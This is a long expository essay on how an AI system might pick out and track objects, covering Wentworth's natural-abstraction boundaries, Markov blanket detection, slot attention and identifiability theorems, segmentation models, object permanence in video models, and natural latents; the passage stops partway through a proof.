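We can use the definition to summarise the flower once we know where it is. Wentworth also uses the size of the summary to find the flower. He is looking for a boundary in spacetime, which encloses a region at every moment of the simulation, and the user has fixed only the region for the first moment.

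Suppose the boundary follows the flower. The shape of the petals affects air currents, raindrops, insects and the image in a passer-by's eye, so the summary has to include it. The exact arrangement of the cells inside the stem has almost no effect at a distance, so the summary can leave it out. Now suppose the flower moves and the boundary stays behind. The flower is now far outside the boundary, but its cells are still in much the same arrangement. Their early arrangement therefore predicts their later one in great detail, so the summary has to include all of it.

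We can measure this with *mutual information*, the amount that one set of variables tells us about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) · log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y))],

where the sum runs over all combinations of values. The result is in bits, and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. If X tells us nothing about Y, the result is zero. Wentworth defines the flower by a boundary that is *locally minimal*, meaning that small changes to the boundary would not reduce the size of the summary needed to capture all of this information.

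### A block on a grid

The calculation is easy to do for a small grid of black and white squares. Let the "flower" be a three-by-three block whose pattern we choose with nine coin tosses. At each time step, the block moves four columns to the right and keeps its pattern, while all the squares outside it get new random colours. A lamp far from the block is lit if most of the block's squares are black. We count the squares that touch the boundary as "in between" and everything beyond them as far away.

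| Boundary | What the summary has to contain | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Moves with the block | Whether most of its squares are black | 1 bit |
| Stays where the user drew it | The colour of each of the nine squares | 9 bits |
| Moves with the block and also encloses the lamp | Nothing | 0 bits |

If the boundary moves with the block, the lamp is the only thing outside it that depends on the pattern, and the lamp has an even chance of being lit. If the boundary stays where it is, the whole pattern appears outside it at the next tick, which is 9 bits because there are 512 equally likely patterns. So the boundary that moves with the block scores better on the measure, even though it encloses a completely different set of grid squares at each tick.

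The last row shows a loophole. The summary shrinks to nothing if the boundary encloses everything that the block affects. Wentworth considers a similar case, in which the boundary follows every particle that interacts with the flower. To prevent this, he adds the complexity of the boundary to the size of the summary. On the grid, specifying where the lamp is would take more than one bit, so enclosing it would no longer reduce the total.

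The complexity term is also needed to settle exactly where the block's edge is, though the measure can find the block without it. Suppose the boundary drops one corner of the block after the first tick. The missing square touches the boundary, so it isn't far away, and the summary is still one bit. Only the extra complexity of the notched shape counts against this boundary.

Counting bits can't distinguish between boundaries if we know the pattern in advance, because every boundary then needs zero bits. Wentworth thinks that even a superintelligence that knows every molecule precisely should be able to use the concept of a flower. He therefore requires the summary to also predict the effects of changes that someone might make. Flipping one square of the block at the start always makes a difference outside the boundary that stays behind, but it makes a difference outside the boundary that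 moves with the block only if it changes which colour is in the majority.

### Petals, halves and ships

Quine's linguist could not point at a rabbit without also pointing at its parts, and one of Wentworth's readers raised the same difficulty about the flower. The reader asked how the program could rule out a petal, which is also an object. Wentworth agreed that a boundary around a petal would also be locally minimal, but said the user rules the petal out by drawing the first boundary around the whole flower. He added that the drawing needn't be accurate, because the program can look for the nearest locally minimal boundary. This works as long as that boundary is the one the user had in mind. If a careless line includes half the stem, the program might pick out the flower alone or the flower and its stem.

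The reader's other example was a cubic metre of air. People can refer to one, but Wentworth doesn't count it as an object, because there is no natural answer to where it is five minutes later. It could be the same place, the same molecules, or wherever the wind would have carried it. He said the same of the north half of a flower, adding that no culture has a word for it. He thought a culture might have one if the north half got more sun and so revealed something about the rest of the world. What counts as an object therefore depends partly on which distant things interest us, though Wentworth thinks this leaves far less freedom than drawing boundaries at will.

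The method also picks out things that nobody would think of, such as a flower minus one particular cell. Wentworth accepted this, and argued that a person could keep track of such a thing once someone had pointed it out. A harder case for him was the seat of a chair moulded from one piece of plastic, which people recognise easily but which may have no locally minimal boundary of its own. He tentatively suggested that we keep track of the chair and locate the seat relative to it.

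In some cases the method gives several answers. When a bacterium divides, either of the new cells or both together might continue the original, and there is a locally minimal boundary for each possibility. The same happens when someone replaces a ship's planks one by one and builds a second ship from the old ones. If the old planks go back in a different order, the choice depends on whether how they were joined affects anything we care about. If the second ship matches the original down to the molecule, it is the original under Wentworth's method. One reader thought a program should return "not applicable" in such cases, because the right answer depends on why we are tracking the thing. Wentworth counts the ambiguity in the method's favour because it matches people's own uncertainty about these cases.

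Distance doesn't always hide the details. A physicist with the right equipment could map the inside of a flower from three metres away using microwaves. Wentworth would count the microwaves as "in between", because the detail they carry is lost as soon as they hit ordinary matter. But if somebody installed a scanner, the layout of the flower's veins would matter far away, so the summary would have to include it. A reader of the earlier essay asked about row hammer, a similar problem in computers, in which repeatedly accessing one row of memory disturbs the charges in the next. Programmers can normally ignore individual charges, but an attacker can make them matter.

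### New physics and words without boundaries

Wentworth claims that his method would still work if the simulation switched from classical to quantum physics. This is its main attraction for anyone who wants to give a machine a goal. AIXI-atomic could no longer identify diamond because its utility function relied on finding a particular entry in a particular format, whereas Wentworth's definition refers only to how variables depend on one another. But if the new model has to start from scratch, someone must first redraw the starting boundary in its variables.

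The method covers fewer concepts than people have. One reader suspected that the brain finds recurring patterns and can combine "rubber" and "wine glass" to recognise a rubber wine glass on sight. Wentworth replied that he was looking for the underlying structure that makes such patterns recur. For example, we don't see the cells of a flower, but we expect its veins to have roughly the same layout tomorrow. The reader answered that words like "emotion", "grammar", "running" and "cold" have no such structure behind them because they don't refer to physical objects, and Wentworth agreed. This is a serious limit if the target is a person's welfare, since nobody can draw a boundary around welfare at the start.

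Wentworth didn't have a working program, or even a complete formal definition. As an easier test, he suggested tracking a wave, which moves, changes shape and is made of different particles from one moment to the next. A reader thought a wave was too simple to reveal problems like the one with the petal.

### Objects with a boundary layer

A second method does exist as working code. It looks for a layer that carries all the interaction between the inside of an object and the outside. Such a layer is called a *Markov blanket*, a term that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for networks of variables. If z is the inside, s the surroundings and b the blanket, then

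P(s, z given b) = P(s given b) · P(z given b).

Once we know b, learning about the inside tells us nothing more about the surroundings. According to *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), a cup's blanket is its surface.

A blanket alone doesn't make something an object. If particles affect only their neighbours, every region has a blanket, including Wentworth's cubic metre of air. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, explain that many theorists therefore also required an object to keep the same parts over time. That requirement excludes a flame, which burns new material as it moves along a fuse, but allows any piece of the fuse. Beck and Ramstead drop it and look for the blanket that gives the simplest description of the whole system.

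Their algorithm assumes that a few hidden numbers summarise each of s, b and z, and that these change from one moment to the next by the following rules, where each A is a table of weights:

next s = A₁·s + A₂·b + noise

next b = A₃·s + A₄·b + A₅·z + noise

next z = A₆·b + A₇·z + noise

There is no z in the first rule and no s in the third, so the inside and the surroundings can affect each other only through the blanket. The algorithm then fits this model to measurements of many small elements, such as particles or points along a fuse:

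1. Give each element a label at each moment: inside, blanket or surroundings. An element's measurements depend only on the hidden numbers for its label. A label can change over time, but not directly between inside and surroundings.
2. Estimate the labels, given the current hidden numbers.
3. Estimate the hidden numbers, given the labels.
4. Adjust the weights and repeat.

Beck and Ramstead ran this at least ten times on each system and kept the run with the best score, which rewards a close fit and penalises needless complexity.

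### What the algorithm found

The first system was a simulated Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a swinging ball strikes a row of hanging balls and makes the last one swing outward. An earlier method with fixed blankets always found a single object centred on the middle ball, however many balls were swinging. The new algorithm usually labelled the moving balls as the object and the resting balls as its surroundings, with balls briefly joining the blanket during a collision. In its second most common result, the resting balls were the blanket, with the object on one side and the surroundings on the other. Beck and Ramstead point out that people see the toy both ways.

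They also simulated 200 flames burning along a fuse and gave the algorithm the fuel, oxygen supply and temperature at 200 points. In its best runs, it labelled the flame as the object, with a blanket in front and behind, and the label vanished when the flame went out. In some weaker runs, it labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object.

The experiment closest to Wentworth's garden simulated particles that gather into something like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane. Beck and Ramstead allowed for eleven objects, and the algorithm used five: a disordered state, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. It gave the membrane a new label when the membrane grew rotating arms, but Wentworth's program is supposed to keep following a flower through this sort of change.

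The difference comes from what each method treats as the same. Beck and Ramstead define a type of object by how its boundary behaves, so two objects that interact with their surroundings in the same way belong to the same type, whatever is inside them. Wentworth uses the inside to tell one flower from its twin. Beck and Ramstead's experiment with the Lorenz attractor, a mathematical system in which a single point circles in one region and then switches unpredictably to another, shows the contrast most clearly. Their algorithm labelled the point "object" in one region and "surroundings" in the other. These labels describe the two phases of behaviour well but are poorly suited to tracking the point as a single thing.

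Beck and Ramstead say that their algorithm divides systems up sensibly but does not predict reliably. It treats every departure from its linear rules as noise, and it assumes that the way labels change doesn't depend on what the object is doing.

### How much the modeller decides

The main criticism of Markov blankets is that they belong to a model, so different models of the same system can have different blankets. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg et al., 2022) argues that researchers have confused using blankets to make inferences in a chosen network of variables with using them to locate the physical boundary between an agent and its environment. It argues that the mathematics alone doesn't support the second use.

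Beck and Ramstead concede much of this. They say that their labels have no special metaphysical status and are good only to the extent that they help predict and compress data. Their results also reflect choices they made beforehand, such as what to measure and how many objects to allow. In the cell experiment, they restricted the model in a way that favored compact objects.

The choice of what to measure at the boundary can matter. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) uses simulated chemical spots that grow and divide to test whether the flow of chemicals across a spot's edge is a Markov blanket. If it were, the inside and outside would be independent once the flow was known. They weren't, although a thick band around the spot did separate them. The test used single instants and rough summaries of each side, so it doesn't show that the spots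 lack a blanket in Beck and Ramstead's sense, which concerns the boundary's whole history.

Movement adds a further difficulty. In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, Demski discusses Sam Eisenstat's argument that we can't tell which variables will form an agent's blanket unless we know where the agent will be at each moment, and knowing that means we have already located it by some other means. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm avoids this circularity by estimating the labels and the hidden numbers together. This allows many possible answers, so the algorithm needs a preference for simple descriptions to choose between them.

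That preference doesn't depend on what anyone wants to use the object for. As *Design, Cups, and Blankets* points out, the algorithm picks a blanket only by how well it fits the data. A designer who ran it on the kitchen robot's data might get a region for the cup, for the cup and its saucer, or for everything on the table that moves when someone bumps it. The designer would then have to choose one, as Wentworth's user does by drawing a line around the flower.

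## How vision systems learn to find objects

Wentworth's program could read the position of every particle, and its user outlined the flower for it. The kitchen robot has only a grid of coloured pixels from its camera, and nothing in the grid marks where the cup stops and the table begins. Babies start from much the same position, since nobody can explain to them what an object is. Psychologists were studying how babies divide up a scene long before engineers built systems to do it.

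### What infants treat as one object

The American psychologist Elizabeth Spelke proposed that infants group surfaces into objects mainly by how the surfaces move. On her account, an object is cohesive (its parts stay connected as it moves), bounded (it stays separate from the things it touches), and continuous in its motion (it follows an unbroken path). Infants could use these criteria without knowing what a cup or a rabbit is.

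Philip Kellman and Spelke tested part of the idea in 1983 with four-month-olds. They repeatedly showed each infant a rod sliding from side to side behind a block that hid its middle, until the infant lost interest. Then they took the block away and showed one whole rod and, separately, two short rods with a gap where the block had been. Both displays fitted what the infants had seen. Infants tend to look longer at things that are new to them, and these infants looked longer at the two short rods, which suggests they had taken the partly hidden thing to be a single rod. When the rod behind the block stood still, infants showed no such preference, even though its visible ends matched in colour and lined up.

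Common motion separates the rabbit from the grass, which is the first part of the problem a robot's vision system has to solve. It can't settle Quine's question about the rabbit, because undetached rabbit parts move with the rabbit.

### Slots that compete for an image

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, trained a network to divide still images into objects without showing it a single outline or label. The only thing they scored was how well the network could redraw the image. Its central component is a set of *slots*, each a list of numbers with room to describe any one object:

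1. An ordinary image network turns the picture into a grid of *features*, lists of numbers that describe what is at each position.
2. Each slot gets random starting values, drawn from the same distribution for all of them.
3. The network scores how well each feature matches each slot, then turns the scores for each feature into shares that add up to one across the slots.
4. Each slot takes an average of the features, weighted by its shares.
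5. A small learned network uses that average to update the slot. Steps 3 to 5 run three times in training.
6. A decoder turns each slot separately into a picture and a mask, which gives the slot's claim on each pixel. The masks determine how to blend the pictures into one image.
7. Training adjusts the whole network to reduce the difference between this image and the original.

The competition happens in step 3. If M(i, j) is the score of feature i for slot j, the slot's share of that feature is

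share(i, j) = exp M(i, j) / Σ exp M(i, l),

where the sum runs over all the slots l. Suppose that a patch of the cup's handle scores 2 for one slot and 0 for the only other. The first slot gets 88 per cent of it and the second gets 12 per cent. If the second slot's score rises to 2, each gets half. One slot can therefore gain a feature only at another's expense, which discourages two slots from both describing the cup.

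None of these steps refers to objects. Slots probably come to represent them because each slot holds few numbers, and a red cube takes fewer numbers to describe than half a cube together with half a ball.

On images of up to six plain three-dimensional shapes, the method scored 98.8 on a measure where random grouping gets 0 and perfect grouping gets 100. A version with an ordinary network in place of the slot competition scored 60.4. Because no slot is reserved for a particular kind of object, Locatello and colleagues could raise the number of slots from 7 to 11 after training, and the network still did well on scenes with up to ten shapes. However, one of five training runs on pictures of simple block shapes cut the image into stripes, and the researchers left it out of their average. The method scored 91.3 on flat coloured shapes, but only 69.4 when the shapes were white on black. The scores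 also exclude the background.

They expected complicated backgrounds and textures to cause difficulty, and later work supported this. Redrawing a patterned curtain pixel by pixel takes a lot of numbers, so slots may go to the curtain instead of the cup in front of it. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Shepherding Slots to Objects*, found that background noise interferes with slots and that training on single images gives inconsistent results. Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ContextFusion and Bootstrap*, describe slot methods as too sensitive to low-level features and lacking information about what things are.

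One remedy, used in a system called DINOSAUR, was to train the slots to reconstruct the features of DINO, a network already trained on unlabelled images, instead of pixels. *QASA* (2026) reports that this works better on real images, and that other successors gave the slots more powerful decoders. For video, *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes SAVi, which learns by predicting how each part of the picture will move, and SAVi++, which predicts depth. SAVi thus relies on motion, as did the infants who watched the rod.

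### When the data settle the answer

A network that redraws an image well may still have divided it in the wrong way, as in the stripes example. A learning problem is *identifiable* if the data and the assumptions determine the latent variables, apart from harmless relabelling. The kitchen robot's problem was not identifiable, because a world-model that stored the positions of the cup and the table predicted no better than one that stored the sum and difference of those positions.

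Many researchers hoped to rule out such mixtures by requiring the latent variables to be statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no information about another. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that independence isn't enough. For any two or more independent latent variables with a probability density, there are infinitely many ways to recode them so that every new variable depends on every old one, yet the new set has exactly the same distribution as the old.

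The bell curve gives the simplest example. Let a and b be independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and define

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2.

Then u and v are also independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. If a is an object's size and b its brightness, a network that stores u and v passes every statistical test that a network storing a and b passes, and can produce the same images. But changing only the object's size changes both u and v.

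Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to tell, without the true values, which models had separated the variables well. Their theorem concerns arbitrary data, so it does not rule out that real scenes have a structure a learner could exploit.

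*Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) identifies conditions under which a system can provably learn to represent objects separately. It assumes that an unknown process draws each image from several true slots, each containing the numbers that describe one object. The process is smooth, and the image determines every number in every slot. The process must also be *compositional*, meaning that each pixel depends on at most one slot, and *irreducible*, meaning that an object's pixels can't be split into two groups that share no information.

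To make the second property exact, write J(S) for the table showing how each pixel in a group S responds to a small change in each number in the slot. The rank of this table counts the independent ways in which the group can change. An object is irreducible if, however we split its pixels into two groups S and T,

rank J(S and T together) < rank J(S) + rank J(T).

Suppose a cup can change only in its position along the table. Its left half, its right half, and the whole cup can then each change in one way. Since 1 is less than 1 + 1, the halves belong together. If one slot contained two cups with separate positions, each cup could change in one way and the pair in two. Since 2 is not less than 1 + 1, the slot would contain two objects.

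An encoder learns to work out slots from the image, and a decoder learns to redraw the image from them. Brady and colleagues prove that each learned slot will match exactly one true object if the encoder and decoder lose no information, each pixel of the decoder's output depends on only one slot, and the learned slots contain as many numbers as the true ones. These conditions don't determine the order of the slots or how each slot encodes its object.

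The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a learned slot is responsible for one pixel of the cup and one of the plate. Parts of the cup share information with one another but not with the plate, so storing all the information for both pixels would take up room required for the rest of the scene. Some of the information about at least one of the pixels must therefore go in a different slot. That pixel then depends on two slots, which the second condition forbids.

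The same condition rules out the robot that stored a sum and a difference. The cup's position is half the total of those two numbers, so a pixel on the cup depends on both. If each number counts as a slot, the decoder violates the condition. A network that measured the cup's position from the other corner would satisfy it, and that is a harmless relabelling. The theorem also doesn't require objects to be statistically independent, which matters because cups and tables tend to appear together.

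Brady and colleagues measured how far a decoder departs from the rule by

C = Σ ‖∂x(n)/∂z(k)‖ · ‖∂x(n)/∂z(j)‖,

where x(n) is a pixel, z(k) and z(j) are two different slots, and the sum runs over all pixels and all pairs of slots. C is zero only if no pixel responds to two slots. They trained 180 networks on artificial data, and those with both a low C and a low redrawing error recovered the true slots. On pictures of two to four simple shapes, Slot Attention and two other methods also tended to do better as these two quantities fell. Those methods give their slots more room than the theorem allows, and the slots seemed to hold traces of other objects.

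The assumptions fail in real kitchens, where a pixel on a glass jug also depends on whatever is behind it, a pixel on a shiny kettle depends on what the kettle reflects, and a pixel at the edge of the cereal box depends on both the box and the cup it partly hides. A follow-up theory paper, *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023), gives conditions under which such networks also work on new combinations of familiar objects, but the supporting experiments again use synthetic images.

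### Learning from outlines

By 2025, systems trained on outlined objects were far ahead of slots. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) compared them on computer-generated scenes of realistic objects, with 3 to 10 objects in the easier set and 11 to 23 in the harder one. In this table, "grouping" measures whether each method puts the right foreground pixels together, and "fit" measures how closely its best mask matches each object. Both scores have a maximum of 100.

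| Method | Trained on outlines? | Easier: grouping | Easier: fit | Harder: grouping | Harder: fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotDiffusion | no | 66.9 | 43.6 | 67.6 | 26.4 |
| DINOSAUR | no | 67.0 | 34.5 | 71.1 | 24.2 |
| Fine-tuned DINOSAUR | no | 73.3 | 44.2 | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES | yes | 79.3 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| Segment Anything (SAM) | yes | 79.7 | 73.5 | 84.7 | 69.7 |

HQES learned from about 151,000 images and SAM from 11 million. Neither had trained on these scenes, whereas the fine-tuned version of DINOSAUR had further training. The gap is widest in how closely the methods fit objects in crowded scenes, where the slot methods often outline an object only roughly.

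This is a practical success, but HQES and SAM don't show that a system can work out what counts as one object from images alone, because an outline already reflects somebody's decision about that. Rubinstein and colleagues see little reason to insist that a system should do so. They point out that infants don't learn from still pictures alone either, but also use motion and depth.

Their own experiments show that after a system divides a scene into objects, it still has to choose the right one. They tested a standard network on images in which the main object appears against a background from another picture. Given the whole image, the network classified the object correctly 91.9 per cent of the time. They then used HQES to cut the image into objects and gave the network only one of the pieces. When they used the correct answer to help choose the piece, accuracy rose to 95.2 per cent. When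 an automatic rule chose, accuracy was 88.6 per cent, which is worse than not dividing the image. The right piece was often there, but the rule didn't always pick it.

The third Segment Anything model, SAM 3, addresses this by letting the user name what they want, where earlier versions needed a click or a box in the right place. *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) gives the example of the prompt "segment all ripe apples", which makes SAM 3 search the image for whatever matches. *SAM 3* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, reports that it doubles the performance of earlier systems at this task in both images and video, on a benchmark introduced with the model. The paper also says that the model struggles with terms from outside the domains it was trained on. It will probably outline a cup well, but may not do so for an unusual laboratory part.

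### Which patches belong together

Large vision networks may represent objects even when nobody builds in slots or supplies outlines. A vision transformer, the most common type, cuts an image into small square patches and computes a list of numbers for each. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to tell from two patches' lists whether the patches belong to the same object. The probe multiplies numbers from one list by numbers from the other and adds up the products using learned weights. A probe that always answered "different" would be right 72.6 per cent of the time.

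| Network | What it learned to do | Best probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Give consistent outputs for different views of an image | 90.2% |
| Supervised transformer | Name the main object in an image | 84.2% |
| CLIP | Match images to captions | 82.9% |
| MAE | Fill in missing pixels | 76.3% |

In one photograph, the probe separated overlapping deer and grouped the visible parts of a deer that was partly hidden behind another. When the researchers removed the signal from DINOv2's activations, the network did worse at other tasks, so it seems to use the information rather than just contain it. MAE's low score is consistent with the trouble slots had with pixels. It also shows that networks with similar designs can differ in how well they represent objects, which matters for whether separately trained networks form the same concepts.

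An accuracy of 90 per cent sounds close to a full grasp of objects, but two random patches of the same object are usually near each other. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, a preprint by an independent researcher, separated distance from the other influences. The probability that a probe links two patches of one object follows, approximately,

P(same, at distance d) = a · exp(−d/λ) + c.

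For DINOv3, on a set of everyday photographs, λ was about 5.5 patches and c about 0.43. The probability fell from 0.69 for neighbouring patches to 0.44 for patches more than fifteen apart. On another set of photographs, accuracy on pairs from the same object was 97.5 per cent for the smallest objects and 61.6 per cent for the largest, so a probe of this kind might have more trouble with the table than with the cup.

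The constant c doesn't fade with distance, and Singal finds that it is related more to an object's class than to its identity. The probe is 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, and simple similarity between patches explains less than half of that gap. So if two cups stand side by side, the network's representation may partly merge them. Singal's evidence comes from a few networks and layers. The decline appeared with all three types of probe he tried, though its size depended on the probe.

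### What would move if you pushed it

Outlines also reflect the purposes of whoever draws them. Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering and using Spelke segments*, note that SAM often gives separate segments to the logo on a bottle, a shadow or the lens of a camera, none of which normally moves by itself. They prefer Spelke's test, and define a segment as the pixels that move together under a variety of pushes. Nobody has to push anything, because their system, SpelkeNet, has learned from internet videos to predict motion from a still image:

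1. It predicts which parts of the image could move at all.
2. It picks a point in one of those parts and adds a small movement there, a "virtual poke".
3. It predicts how everything else in the image would move as a result.
4. It repeats this with different pokes, then groups the pixels whose movements go together.

Poking a cup's handle should move the rim too, but not the table. *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling* (2023) used an earlier version of this idea, simulating a push by copying a piece of the image to a new place. It made only one prediction per push, so the result was blurred whenever several movements were possible, as with a person's arm. SpelkeNet instead samples many possible outcomes.

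Venkatesh and colleagues built a test set of 500 images with Spelke segments marked, and report that SpelkeNet does better on it than both SAM and a method based on DINO. The test is bound to suit SpelkeNet, which was designed around movement, because it defines objects by movement. The researchers also removed sky, ground and fixtures such as kitchen sinks from the test set. Existing image-editing programs moved objects more realistically with SpelkeNet's segments than with SAM's, which is more independent evidence for SpelkeNet.

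Poking works clearly for the logo and the shadow, but not for everything. Pushing a saucer usually moves the cup too, while a light push on the cup may leave the saucer behind. Whether the system groups the two into one segment depends on which pushes it tries and how it averages the results.

### Out of sight

All these methods deal with what is in the picture. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman tested whether infants expect a hidden object to go on existing, which psychologists call *object permanence*. They put a box behind a screen that swung back like a drawbridge. Five-month-olds looked longer when the screen swung straight through the space where the box should have been than when the box stopped it.

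Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, asked a similar question about V-JEPA 2, a video model that people have proposed as a world-model for robots. It has an encoder, which represents what is visible, and a predictor, which learns to predict the encoder's representation of hidden regions. Xie and Alanwar generated videos of a ball moving along a line and hid its path from the model after a certain moment. They compared the predictor's output for the hidden region with the encoder's representations of two complete videos, one where the ball continued and one where it vanished. If the output was closer to the first, they counted the ball as still present in the prediction.

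In the middle-sized of three versions, the comparison detected the moving ball in the predictor's output in 92 per cent of 60 scenes at the moment the ball disappeared, and in none 0.27 seconds later. Detection fell about as fast in the other two versions. A trace of the moving ball remained after that, but it was too faint to change the result of the comparison. When the ball had stopped before it was hidden, average scores ranged from 13 to 41 per cent, whereas copying the last visible frame would have scored at least 97 per cent.

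The encoder does not cause this failure. A simple probe of its activations correctly detected whether the ball was present in every scene. When a box closed over the ball and moved off, the probe could still identify what was inside with at least 91 per cent accuracy for the next three and a half seconds. The same sort of probe, applied to the predictor's output, found the ball in 2 per cent of scenes after half a second, and then in none. However, the encoder processes the whole clip at once, including the part before the box closed, so its result isn't memory in the sense a robot needs. Results also depend on how much of the scene is visible. With 90 per cent of the remaining picture hidden as well, as in the model's training, the moving ball stayed detectable in the middle-sized version for 1.1 seconds.

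Other types of model failed in other ways. VideoMAE, which fills in missing pixels, kept almost no information about the hidden object. Cosmos, which predicts the next piece of a video from the earlier ones, predicted that a ball would be in a box after about two seconds in 87 per cent of scenes when the box was stationary, but in 23 per cent when the box had moved. A robot relying on such a model might keep track of a cup in a cupboard but not one in a bag that somebody carried out of the room.

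Extra training can help V-JEPA 2's predictor keep track of hidden objects, but it can also introduce new errors. After 3,000 steps on artificial scenes with containers, the predictor kept the ball in the box in every scene for almost three seconds. But its predictions had also become rigid, and when the end of a video showed the ball's path empty, it still put the ball in the hidden stretch in most scenes for 1.6 seconds. After training on natural video with a different pattern of hidden regions, the model tended to leave a moving ball frozen where it was last seen.

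Scores on a standard test can hide all of this. The test measures whether a model finds physically impossible videos more surprising than possible ones. The container training raised the middle-sized version's accuracy from 84.2 to 93.3 per cent, but similar training without containers raised it to about 94 per cent, and training on scenes where every object jumped to a random place in each frame still raised it to 88.7. The improvement is therefore weak evidence of object permanence. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) also criticizes existing tests because most cover only two-dimensional scenes, and it proposes a large set of three-dimensional training and test videos. Xie and Alanwar themselves used simple generated scenes, and they did not test the newer V-JEPA 2.1 or the version meant for controlling robots, so those may do better.

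### From an object in view to a target

Even if the kitchen robot has the best of these systems and finds the cup in every frame where it is visible, the designer can't simply write a goal about the cup. In Slot Attention, the slots have no fixed order because they start from random values. The cup may be in the second slot for one image and the fifth for the next, so a goal about the second slot would switch from the cup to a plate or a spoon. Video versions are designed to keep slots consistent from frame to frame, but this won't help if the cup goes into a cupboard and the system loses it. When a cup comes out again, the robot needs a way to tell whether it is the same one.

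Naming the target has a similar weakness. The word "cup" applies to every cup in view, but the owner may have meant the one their grandmother left them. Clicking on the right cup identifies it in one scene. If it is then washed and left on the rack beside an identical cup, the robot needs a record of which is which, and DINO's features are least reliable at telling identical objects apart.

The right way to divide a scene also depends on the task. To carry a bottle, a robot needs to treat the bottle and its label as one object because they move together, and SpelkeNet would segment them that way. If the robot has to peel off the label, it needs a separate segment for the label, which SAM would produce and SpelkeNet would not.

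Even a perfect outline is only a fact about the image. If the robot hangs up the photograph of the laid table, a segmentation system will cleanly outline the cup in it. SpelkeNet would probably outline it too, since it predicts from a still picture that the cup would slide if pushed. Actually pushing the pictured cup would show that it doesn't slide, but the robot has a reason to try this only if its goal concerns the cup and not the outline.

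## Natural latents: when two observers must share a concept

Even if a vision system outlines the cup perfectly, the kitchen robot's designer still has to find the cup in the robot's world-model. This would be much easier if Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis were true, because people and robots would tend to form the same concepts.

In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) separate two claims that are often conflated. The *universality hypothesis* is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions, which needs evidence from brains and networks. The *redundant information hypothesis* is that natural abstractions depend on information that many parts of a system each carry, such as the speed of a gear, which can be measured from any patch of its metal. This second hypothesis is about what kind of mathematics describes the shared concepts, if there are any. Wentworth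 and Lorell have proved a theorem about when one observer's concept must be recoverable from another's. It bears mainly on the second hypothesis, because it doesn't show that real minds meet its conditions.

Universality could also be partly true. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but will learn it from a few examples. Chan and colleagues include in the hypothesis the claim that any general intelligence can learn natural abstractions this way when it needs them. If that were false, people and an AI might each use natural abstractions but have few in common.

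### Learning a word from three examples

Wentworth and Lorell's first piece of evidence is that babies learn new words from only a handful of examples. Suppose a child knows of 100 things, and a new word could apply to any selection of them. The word then has 2^100 possible meanings. Each time an adult says whether the word applies to something, the answer can at best halve the possibilities, so the child would need all 100 answers. Three answers can distinguish at most eight meanings, so a child who learns the word from three must have narrowed the possibilities to about eight beforehand.

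This explains how children avoid the problem Quine's linguist faces, but not where the short list comes from. The list might reflect the structure of the world, or an inherited bias that children share with the adults who teach them. Chan and colleagues treat similarities between people as only weak evidence about minds in general.

As Wentworth points out, noise wipes out most details at a distance. This also gives very different minds a reason to use the same concepts. A mouse fleeing a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is running, but not how each of the cat's hairs is moving. An animal with quite different goals would have the same reason to ignore the hairs.

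Even when two observers must share a concept, its boundaries may not be fixed in advance. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that people on different continents have formed similar concepts without coordinating, but that the boundaries of high-level concepts have repeatedly changed as inquiry went on.

### Alice, Bob and two observables

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a model of the same environment. Both models give the same probability to every combination of values of two observables, X₁ and X₂, which might be two photographs of a kitchen. Alice and Bob may disagree about other observables and may use completely different latent variables to explain X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever latent he uses.

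The answer depends on two properties. A latent L *mediates* between the observables if they are independent once we know L:

P(X₁, X₂ given L) = P(X₁ given L) · P(X₂ given L).

For example, if someone repeatedly rolls a die of unknown bias, early rolls help us predict later ones only because they give us information about the bias, so the bias mediates between them. Wentworth and Lorell require both agents' latents to mediate, because a latent is meant to explain why observables are correlated.

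A latent is *redundant* if either observable alone is enough to work it out:

L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂),

where f₁ and f₂ are fixed rules. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a picture of it, because any patch of the frame shows the colour. A latent that is both a mediator and redundant is a *natural latent*.

Real cases are only approximate, so we need to measure the errors. H(L given X) is the average uncertainty about L, in bits, that remains after we see X. It is zero if X determines L, so the redundancy errors are H(L given X₁) and H(L given X₂). The mediation error is the amount of information X₁ and X₂ still share once we know L.

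### Why the guarantee holds

The main step is to show that any mediator M determines any redundant variable R. In the exact case, the argument is short:

1. Fix a value of M. X₁ and X₂ are now independent.
2. Work out R twice, once from X₁ and once from X₂. Since the observables are independent, so are the two results.
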